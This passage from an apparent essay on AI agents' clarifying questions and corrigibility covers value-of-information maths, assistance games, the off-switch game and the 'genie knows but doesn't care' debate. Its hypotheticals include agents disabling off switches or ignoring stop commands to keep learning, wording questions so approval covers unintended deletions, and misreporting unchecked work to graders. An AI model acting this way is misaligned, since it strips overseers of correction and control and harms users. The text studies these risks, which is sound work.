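Suppose that the right deletion is worth 10 to the employee, doing nothing is worth 0, and permanently deleting the wrong files is worth −100. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. A question costs *c*, which covers her time, her irritation and the delay. The value of asking is

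V = Σᵣ *p*(*r*) maxₐ *u*(*a*, *r*) − maxₐ Σᵣ *p*(*r*) *u*(*a*, *r*) − *c*,

where *p*(*r*) is the probability that the agent gives to reading *r*, and *u*(*a*, *r*) is the payoff of action *a* if *r* is what she meant. The first term is what the agent can expect if it will know the reading before it acts. The second is the best it can expect if it acts on its present belief.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to reading A (files older than 90 days) and 0.2 to reading B (files made by the retired tool). Deleting by age has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and deleting by tool has an expected payoff of −78. If the agent can't ask, its best option is to do nothing, which has a payoff of 0. If it asks, it will delete the right files and get 10 under either reading, so asking has an expected payoff of 10 − *c*.

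| Belief in A and B | Loss from a wrong deletion | Best choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 100 | do nothing (0) | 10 − *c* |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 5 | delete by age (7) | 3 − *c* |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 100 | delete by age (7.8) | 2.2 − *c* |

The agent is equally unsure in the first two rows, with an entropy of 0.72 bits in both, but the question is worth much more in the first. A rule of asking whenever entropy exceeds a certain level would treat the two alike. Splitting reading A into two versions that pick out the same files would also change the entropy, but not the value of asking.

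If a question carries a penalty of 3, asking is worth −0.8 in the last row, so the agent deletes by age. With this penalty and a permanent loss, it asks only when its confidence in A is below about 97.3 percent. The calculation is correct given the agent's belief, but that belief may be incomplete. If the employee meant reading C (the duplicates in one folder), which the agent never considered, she loses 100, and the formula did not include that risk.

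Reserving some probability for "something else" changes the decision. If the agent sets aside 0.05, its confidence in A falls to 0.931, and deleting by age is worth only 2.4. Asking is worth about 7.6 − *c*, well above zero when *c* is 3, provided the question lets her explain a reading the agent hasn't thought of. However, an agent that always reserves 0.05 can never be more than 95 percent confident in A, so at these stakes it will ask before every permanent deletion. That seems right for several thousand business files but absurd for an empty temporary folder. A wrong deletion there would do almost no harm, so under the same formula the agent would go ahead without asking.

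The agent can also make a wrong guess less harmful. If it moves the files to a folder from which the employee can restore them for a month, the loss from a wrong guess might be 5 instead of 100. At 98 percent confidence, a question is then worth only 0.3 − *c*. Moving the files also protects her if she meant C, which a question limited to A and B might not do. But it protects her only if she discovers the mistake within the month.

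### Assistants that work this out

Engineers made robots account for uncertainty about instructions before they applied this kind of calculation to assistants. In 2023, a group at Princeton University and Google developed a method called KnowNo. Tech Briefs gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists four possible actions and gives each a probability. If more than one action passes a threshold, the robot asks for clarification. Here the actions for both bowls pass, so it asks which bowl to use. In another example, a person points out an apple and a dirty sponge, says "It is rotten" and asks the robot to dispose of it. Composting the apple gets a much higher probability than any other action, so the robot does it without asking.

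KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction. Engineers run the model on example tasks with known right answers, and choose the threshold so that the right action would have passed it in, say, 95 percent of them. For new tasks of the same kind, the right action will then pass about as often. The user picks the percentage, and would pick a higher one for a surgical robot than for one that tidies a living room. That choice reflects how serious a mistake would be for the job as a whole, but the same threshold applies to putting the wrong bowl on a shelf and putting the metal one in the microwave.

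Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, a paper from September 2026, built the value of asking into assistants directly. For questions with several meanings, their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five accounts of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
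2. The model drafts five clarifying questions and simulates the answer that a user with each of the five intents would give.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates the probabilities, drafts a reply and estimates how well the reply would serve the user.
4. It takes the best question and asks it if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Otherwise it replies at once.

An appendix to the paper proves that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question never has negative value to an agent that chooses the best action on its current belief. Such an agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof also shows that a question has no value to an agent that won't change its plan. If the employee's agent will delete by date whatever she replies, its question only wastes her time.

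Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks in which a simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched an assistant that always asks, using an eleventh of the questions. Choosing questions well therefore seems to have reduced the number needed, while the examples accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction.

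On ambiguous trivia questions, the main benefit was again efficiency. With a small Llama model, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553 out of 1, after 5.6 questions per conversation. A variant that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty never exceeded 0.54, even with nine questions. Sampling twenty replies and taking a vote scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but took more computation. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR reached 0.56 to 0.57 with only two to four questions and corrections in total, because answering and being corrected often gave it as much information as asking first. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at any reasoning effort above low. The extra reasoning apparently went into improving its answers rather than deciding whether to ask.

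These tests leave out the hardest part of the exports case, because a wrong answer earned no reward but did no damage. The users were simulated, and the penalty for asking a question depended mostly on its length. REVOIR also estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the intent it ranks most likely, so a confident system's estimate is close to zero even when all five of its guesses are wrong.

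### Assistance games

REVOIR rests on a more general model of how to help someone without fully knowing what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ. The human knows its value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's aim is always to get the human what she wants. If it sees her drink coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Researchers now call this kind of game an assistance game.

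Both players gain when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to pay attention. In one example, a person wants a mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were acting alone, she would make two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. But a robot that starts out thinking every value of θ equally likely would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better if she considers what the robot will infer from her action, much as a speaker chooses words by considering how a hearer will understand them.

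The early experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, so the size of the problem is no longer a decisive objection.

### The off-switch game

The same model gives a reason why an agent should let people stop it. In a companion paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three options: carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Let *U* be the plan's worth to the human, which the robot doesn't know. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's belief, and switching off is worth 0. If the human stops bad plans and only bad plans, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

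Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

If asking for permission takes no time or effort, the value of asking is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad.

For the exports, the agent would show the employee the list of 4,000 files and wait. At 98 percent confidence in A, waiting is worth 9.8 and deleting at once is worth 7.8, so the chance to veto adds 2, not counting her time. Asking which reading she meant adds slightly more, 2.2, because a veto stops the wrong deletion but doesn't get the right one done. But she can also veto the list if she meant C, a reading the agent hasn't considered.

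The result depends on the human making good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The employee may also err. Suppose she makes the wrong decision about a list with probability *e*, whether the list is right or wrong. At 98 percent confidence, waiting is then worth 9.8 − 11.8*e*, which is less than the 7.8 from acting without her once *e* exceeds about 17 percent. If she errs more often than that, perhaps because she rejects long lists without reading them, an agent that maximises expected payoff will stop consulting her.

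An overconfident agent is hard to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the agent less sure of itself strengthens its incentive to wait, but that an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will obey a request to shut down. For example, the agent must know what the human has observed, and the human must never request a shutdown when none is needed. An agent with access to files that the employee has never opened could easily fail to meet the first condition. It may decide that she objected only because she lacked information, when she may have had a reason that the agent doesn't know about.

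### What happens when the agent stops being uncertain

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about *U* only by waiting for the human's decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked on how to keep advanced AI under human control, objects that a capable agent would have other ways to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents the objection with an AI that considers three possible goals, one of which is right. When it starts to pursue the first, it sees its programmers walk towards the off switch, infers that this goal was wrong, and gives the other two equal probability. If no outcome is good under both remaining goals, and people know which goal is right, letting them switch it off looks better to the AI than pursuing a compromise.

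But the AI can also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is better than people at achieving goals, it will expect this to produce the best outcome. It doesn't have to finish learning before it resists, because it can foresee that it will know more later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the agent and letting the employee delete the exports by hand would be worth 8, since she is slower and may miss some. An agent that ignored her command to stop, read her mail until it was sure what she meant and then deleted the files would expect a value of 10. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to find out what she wants, but not necessarily by obeying her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

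Defenders of assistance games can answer that the AI in this story does nothing wrong unless it is mistaken. If it will learn what people want and achieve it better than they could, then people should, by their own standards, let it continue. If it is wrong about either, the fault comes from its starting assumptions or its reasoning, not from learning more. On this view, the objection is to bad priors, the probabilities the AI starts with.

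This answer correctly locates the problem but doesn't remove it. People want an off switch for the case in which the AI's assumptions are wrong in a way nobody has spotted. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and may ask about it, but no answer will make it doubt the paperclips. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* calls for an attitude closer to humility, in which the AI allows that its whole formula for learning what people want may be wrong, and doesn't treat this as just one more possibility to average over. There is no accepted formal account of that attitude.

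The same limit affects the employee's agent on a small scale. It can be rightly uncertain between A and B, ask her, and become fully confident when she answers "by age". If she has forgotten the file that the auditors want, the agent no longer has any doubt that would lead it to check.

### When the starting assumptions are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error removes an AI system's incentive to obey. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can recommend an action. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

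The faulty system is still uncertain about θ and still learns from what the human tells it. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no advice about θ can change its choice. One time in twenty, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected payoff by 2.5 in a game where she can win at most 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system's calculations give it no reason to obey.

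Carey then considers a system with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system ignores her, which gives an expected payoff of 0.9. The rule fails if the system can avoid situations where the command is available. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't work either, because a correctly built system would also shut down and get nothing done. Compensating it for exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the command slightly reduces its reward, and fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

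These numbers come from games that Carey designed to show that such errors can happen, so they do not show how common the errors are. Carey argues that programmers can check one small shutdown module more easily than an entire set of assumptions about human values. The *Off-Switch Game* theorem is correct, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs about θ are the right ones given its evidence, and an off switch matters most when that assumption is false.

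Even without a programming error, a robot that infers a person's goal can also become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, a person who wants the first shape must place a block at the side, while a person who wants the second can place it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that people act as if they were building alone. When the person places the block at the side, the robot's probability for the first shape goes from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

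If *b* was below one third, the result is below one half. A robot that assigned the second shape a probability above two thirds will therefore complete it, and the person can do nothing at that point to prevent it. This happens because the robot treats her correction as a move she might well have made anyway, not because it is resisting her.

The robot can solve this by assuming that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top, so a block at the side suggests that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of tasks, one round of this reasoning lets the person convey any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Similar reasoning applies in conversation. If the agent announces that it will delete by age and the employee replies "the *old* ones", her words still fit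 reading A. But she probably wouldn't have repeated herself if the agent had understood, so the agent should treat the reply as evidence for B.

Other researchers don't want to rely on uncertainty at all. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of settings, maximising a single reward cannot meet five standard criteria for accepting correction. The paper proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with obedience to shutdown above success at the task. A similar rule for the exports would forbid the agent from permanently deleting them without confirmation, however confident it was. The employee would have to give a few needless confirmations, but the rule would protect her when the agent's probabilities were badly wrong, which calculating the value of asking cannot do.

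### Asking or predicting the answer

An agent that knows the employee well might predict her answer instead of asking for it. In a discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, debate how far this could go. Christiano compares a system that consults a person at certain points with a modified version that consults her only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what she would say. He argues that the modified version can fail disastrously only if it predicts wrongly or the original would have failed too. The original needs a person for every decision of any length, which soon becomes impractical.

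Yudkowsky replies that predicting everything people care about may be much harder than following a narrow order cautiously. An AI could make a burrito, avoid needless side effects and report any large ones, even if it could not predict what people would think in the long run of AIs making burritos. Christiano doubts that one can define "needless side effects" without predicting what people would object to.

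An agent can use a predicted answer to judge whether a real one would be worth having, as REVOIR does with simulated answers. But a predicted answer can't settle the agent's doubt, because it comes from the same belief that left the doubt. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.8 and simulates the employee's reply, it will get "by age" about eight times in ten and learn nothing more about what she meant. If it hasn't thought of duplicates, the simulated employee will never answer "neither, I meant the duplicates". The occasional real question in Christiano's scheme is therefore worth more than the one decision it settles, because it also shows how often the predictions are wrong.

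### Users who do not have the answer

All these calculations assume that the user could answer if asked. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when the user can't. In its main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the shop's records, payments that time out have usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction will therefore charge customers twice. The owner never meant to allow that, but if the agent asked her "Should I retry every failed payment?", she might well say yes.

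Annotators read 100 of the real coding sessions in SWE-chat and found that in 56 percent, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52 percent before the user stated them. Some of the evidence, such as error messages, appeared only as the work went on, so the agent couldn't have inferred all of these requirements at the start. The annotators also knew how each session had ended, which makes a requirement look easier to foresee.

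Liu and colleagues then built TiGanEval, a test with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and the agent can discover the rest from files, records or experiments. A language model plays the user, who begins with the same partial understanding. If the agent submits work that breaks a requirement, the user sees a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new instruction.

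| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, after up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

Across the eight frontier models tested, the partial instruction lowered the share of tasks on which a model met all five requirements on its first attempt by 53 to 67 percentage points. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers built the tasks so that following the instruction alone would fail, and missing one requirement counted as failing the task. But the models had access to everything they needed, and most of them could do the work when given the requirements in writing.

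In one version of the test, models had to take the instruction as the complete specification. In another, their prompt described it as evidence about what the project needed, which raised the average share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points, depending on the model. Having the agent write a plan before it started did not raise the number of tasks completed for any of the three models tried, apparently because the agent often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

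Feedback helped mainly with problems the user had already noticed. After the first attempt, models met 37 to 59 percent of the requirements behind a reported problem by their next submission, but at most 18 percent of the remaining requirements before anyone complained about them. They often fixed the reported case but still broke the general rule.

The researchers examined 100 failed attempts. The most common fault, found in 25 of them, was replacing a rule documented in the project with one the agent had made up. In another 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem but never fixed it. In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted that belief. Asking the user better questions would not have prevented most of these failures, because the agent had the information and didn't use it.

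In the exports case, the agent should weigh whether to look things up just as it weighs whether to ask. Suppose a colleague arranged with the auditors to keep one file and never told the employee. If the agent asks her whether to keep anything, she will say no, and the agent will be more confident but no better informed. Searching the company's mail for "exports" might take a few seconds and reveal the arrangement. The agent should then tell her about it rather than silently keep the file because of an old message, since she may know that the audit is over.

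Looking also has limits. No record will settle what the employee wants if she left no trace of it or has not yet decided.

### The developers' own rules

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, an assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user for more information. In ordinary conversation, it should often make a reasonable attempt, state its assumptions and invite the user to correct them. It should take more care with actions that have side effects, especially when they are hard to reverse.

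Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on inference. It says Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude pose a question while continuing to work, or make its choices clear and reversible. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

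Under either document, an agent handling the exports should look for evidence of what the employee meant and confirm with her before permanently deleting anything. The documents differ more when little is at stake. The Model Spec puts more weight on telling the user what the assistant has assumed, and the constitution puts more on working out what the user would have wanted. The user can correct a stated assumption, whereas even a good inference can be wrong without anyone noticing. Neither document quantifies the stakes, so the model has to judge them. Measurements of how often models fail to ask show that such guidance doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes.

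In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, and less often to clarify a vague request.

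An agent that asks when a question is useful should ask more on complex tasks, because they can be interpreted in more ways and a wrong start wastes more work. But an agent that asked at random intervals would also ask more on complex tasks, because they tend to be long. To tell which explanation fits Claude Code, we would need to know whether its questions changed what it did next, and how often it went ahead when a question would have prevented a mistake.

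## The argument that a system could understand and not care

The calculations in the previous section scored each action by its worth to the employee. An agent that scored actions by something else could work out which files she meant by "Delete the old exports" and still delete others. Several writers on AI safety expect advanced systems to fail this way unless someone prevents it, but critics reply that the idea contradicts itself.

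### A wish with something missing

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair owns one, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he scans her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

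He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He wants her alive, unhurt and not terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. Each patch covers one case he has thought of. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A description of all the judgements a person would make is finite but very long.

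The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story can't show that a system might understand a wish and ignore it. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that the essay is about how complex human values are, and therefore how much a designer must build into an AI's goals. He says he never meant to suggest that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would be unable to predict what people value.

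Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2013 that a system could understand what someone means and not care. His title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan. In his story, someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. It seems to him that the genie must have been too stupid to understand him, too weak to deliver, or built to hate him, but he overlooks the possibility that it understood him perfectly and his meaning had no influence on what it was trying to achieve.

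### The argument in steps

The two essays together suggest the following argument:

1. A system capable enough to be dangerous can work out what people want.
2. What a system does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, and better beliefs do not by themselves change its goals.
3. People set those goals before the system had this understanding, and may have failed to put what they wanted into them.
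4. A system with the wrong goals has no reason, judged by those goals, to replace them.
5. So a system could know exactly what people want and do something else.

Critics accept step 1, and their own case depends on it. Step 2 is central to the argument. A swindler may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do, and a chess player who works out what her opponent wants will try to prevent it.

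The formula for the value of asking shows the same thing. Suppose the agent scores each deletion by the gigabytes it frees, whatever the employee meant. It can delete the files older than 90 days (reading A), the retired tool's files (reading B), or all 4,300 files that fall under either reading. The last option frees the most space, so the agent takes it whether it gives reading B a probability of 0.2 or 1. No answer from the employee would change its plan, so the value of asking is −*c*, where *c* is the penalty for asking. An observer might conclude that the agent had missed the ambiguity, even though it could have described both readings in detail.

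Defenders of step 2 often compare people with the process that made them. Natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to children, but people who learn this do not give up contraception. The comparison is imperfect, since evolution doesn't intend anything, but it does show that someone can understand where a motive came from and still have it. People's goals do sometimes change when they learn more, so step 2 says only that the change isn't automatic.

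An obvious reply to step 3 is that the builders could tell the system to adopt the right goals once it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger answers that they would have to write this instruction without the superintelligence's help, in terms that the less capable early system can follow, and any mistake in it would carry over.

Step 4 holds for a system that compares possible futures by its present goal, though not every system does this. If the agent judges futures by gigabytes freed, a future in which it serves the employee's wishes is worse, so it would not choose to become that kind of agent.

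The argument shows only that understanding without caring is possible. Bensinger argues that it is likely, because capability helps with nearly any goal, so many people will build it in, whereas concern for human values helps with very few. Builders can also improve capability gradually and see the results, but a system with nearly the right values may be no safer than one with the wrong ones. How strong these reasons for worry are depends on how people build AI.

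### Smiling faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that a superintelligent machine should value human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this scenario a contradiction because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

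The contradiction disappears if the machine has two parts that can recognise faces, its general knowledge of the world and the component that scores outcomes. The machine could then know that the pictures are not people and still make them, because the scoring component rates them highly.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes a better objection from Hibbard, that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any person, so it is unfair to assume a poor one. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training examples do not guarantee that a recogniser will correctly classify objects unlike any of them, and a powerful machine can make such objects. A perfect recogniser of smiling human faces would not solve the problem either, since the machine would then fill the galaxy with them, which is not what anyone means by happiness.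 Better recognition corrects a machine's mistakes about its target but not the choice of target. Hibbard later gave up the proposal.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks a family of such stories. In the one that gives the paper its name, a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore asks us to imagine the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error has clearly misled it, and that they want it to abandon the plan. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

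In Loosemore's view, a machine could reply like this only under what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A system built on this doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning may have failed, even when faced with evidence that its conclusion is unsound. But an intelligent system would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a search early. If it followed the doctrine, it would accept that it is fallible while acting as if it were not. Loosemore thinks it would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

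When Loosemore posted the argument on LessWrong, several readers replied that nobody had assumed the doctrine. The nanny can doubt any of its beliefs, and it can agree that its programmers meant something else and that the drip horrifies them. None of this affects whether the drip will produce the brain chemistry that the nanny's goal specifies. Because a goal, unlike a belief, makes no claim about the world that evidence could count against, the nanny has nothing to correct when it learns that its programmers regret the goal they chose.

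Loosemore answered that the doctrine was only a label for the behaviour these writers predict, in which a machine realises that its plan is foolish and carries it out anyway. The paper describes a different doctrine, in which a machine knows that its reasoning is fallible but treats it as infallible. That is a contradiction, but a machine can know that its makers wanted something else and still not do it without contradicting itself.

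In the same discussion, Loosemore argued that a machine so prone to absurd plans would make them throughout its development, and would never learn enough to outwit anyone. This objection is stronger because it is about how likely such a machine is. It would succeed if the machine were rigid about everything, but a machine can drop subgoals that stop serving its main goal, and become very capable without ever questioning the main goal itself. The objection does apply to machines whose faults show early, because their builders would notice and fix them.

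### What the goal refers to

Much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "programmed to maximise human happiness". The machine's goal might be to raise some measured quantity that the programmers took to be a sign of happiness, such as the level of a brain chemical, or it might be to bring about whatever the programmers meant by "happiness". If the goal is what the programmers meant, their protests are evidence that the drip fails to achieve it, and ignoring them would be as irrational as Loosemore says. If the goal is to raise the measured quantity, the protests are irrelevant to it.

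Loosemore is therefore right about any machine that aims to do what people meant. But as Bensinger argues, understanding what people meant doesn't give a machine that aim, and someone has to build it in.

Loosemore suggests "checking code", a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this and objected that a machine designed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire their brains before checking with them.

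The answer depends on how the check works. If approval adds points to a total, the machine can gain points by manufacturing approval. If every plan needs approval before it can go ahead, the machine would need approval before rewiring someone's brain, so Yudkowsky's example fails. But the builders must still define what counts as asking and approving. If the employee's agent needs a "yes" before it deletes anything, it could ask "Shall I tidy up the storage?" and take her answer as permission to delete all 4,300 files.

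Loosemore also doubts that anyone will build machines with a single explicit goal and a logical engine to pursue it. He points out that no such machine has ever had general intelligence, whereas about seven billion people do, and their behaviour comes from a great many weak constraints that settle into a compromise. Later events have supported him on this point, since today's language models are neural networks, which are more like a system of weak constraints than a logical engine. But people often understand exactly what someone else wants and ignore it, so this kind of design doesn't guarantee that a system will care.

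### GPT-4 and the dispute of 2023

By 2023, a machine could handle ordinary instructions sensibly. GPT-4, released that March, would not have suggested blowing up a building to get someone out of it. In October, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, should now think that making AI do what people want is easier than they had thought.

Barnett distinguished three things: an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about the outcomes the function ranks highly. He argued that MIRI had treated the function as a hard problem in its own right, but he did not accuse MIRI of having predicted that advanced AI would misunderstand people. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the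 broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Mickey's instruction left out nearly everything else he cared about. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to supplying what was missing, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, which was much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine: the machine might need them, but they had never been the main obstacle. He acknowledged that MIRI had not expected anything like GPT-4, and so had not worded its older explanations with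 such a system in mind. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

Soares pointed to the abstract of his earlier paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also questioned how much GPT-4 had contributed to the function, arguing that answering moral questions as well as a person does is not the same as identifying what would still be good if a powerful system pursued it to the limit.

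Suppose, using invented numbers, that the function works well but gives top marks to one terrible plan in every 100,000. An agent that compares three plans will almost never encounter one. An agent that searches a million plans will find about ten, and may well choose one of them. The same function could therefore be good enough for the exports but dangerous for a system that searches many more plans.

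Another participant summed up Barnett's view as the idea that a program could now contain the line "call GPT and ask it what's good". A critic replied that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask, which nobody would call progress. The comparison is unfair because a language model, unlike a stranger, can check thousands of decisions in detail. But neither can make the rest of the program act on the answer.

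Barnett has the stronger argument about step 3, at least for everyday tasks. Designers no longer have to list everything a person might mind about a flooded room, which used to look very hard. Step 2 is unaffected, because a system could consult an excellent account of human wishes and give it no weight.

### What the genie doesn't care about

The participants also disagreed about what Bensinger's slogan means. Many people take it to describe an AI that hears an instruction, knows what the speaker wants, and disobeys because it doesn't care about the instruction. Barnett took it to describe an AI that cares intensely about the goal its programmers gave it, but not about what they intended the goal to achieve.

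Bensinger's essay supports both readings. He writes that the genie would heed spoken commands, if at all, in whatever way best suited its own values. He also writes that the programmers' imperfect initial grasp of human values continues to drive the finished system's behavior long after the system has come to understand those values better than they did.

The two readings call for different remedies. If the employee's agent frees as much space as possible because its developers told it to, they can fix the problem by giving it a better goal. If it pursues an aim of its own regardless of the goal they give it, a better goal won't help, and they would have to find out how their training produced that aim.

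### From written goals to trained ones

In the essays of 2007 and 2013, programmers write a goal into a hypothetical machine, but whatever aims a language model has come from its training.

This reverses the order of events in step 3. Bensinger assumed that builders must fix a system's goals before it can understand them. But a language model learns a great deal about what people want before its developers train it as an assistant, and they can use its understanding in that training. For example, they can have a model grade replies against a written description of good conduct, without having to define "happiness" or "old exports" in code.

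There is also a gap between what developers want and what their training rewards. Suppose one agent aims to do what users want, and another aims to do what graders will approve of. Where graders approve of exactly what users want, the two agents behave alike and get the same scores, so training cannot favour one over the other. They differ only where graders can't see the result or misjudge it. For example, a grader who reads "I've removed the old exports" but can't check the storage will approve whether or not the agent removed them.

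Training can also produce habits that nobody wanted. One long-time user reported asking ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme. It kept writing rhyming verses, even after correctly identifying the words that rhymed. In a separate session, it could explain what rhyme was. An older and much weaker model, which had not had the same training on human preferences, wrote an unrhymed poem without difficulty. It would be odd to say that ChatGPT had a goal of rhyming. Its knowledge of rhyme did not control what it wrote, as with GPT-4o's failed ABAB poem.

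Step 4 is also less secure for trained models. It assumes that the system has a stable goal it would want to protect, but a language model may have only tendencies that vary with the prompt and that developers can change by further training. One participant in the 2023 dispute suggested that current models do care about users' wishes to some extent, and that the open question was whether this would remain true of much more powerful systems, which might also have other aims or might misapply what they had learned when faced with new situations. That is a better question for trained models than whether they care at all. The old argument shows that a model's good understanding is no evidence that it will respect people's wishes, but not that it will disregard them.

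### Three kinds of not caring

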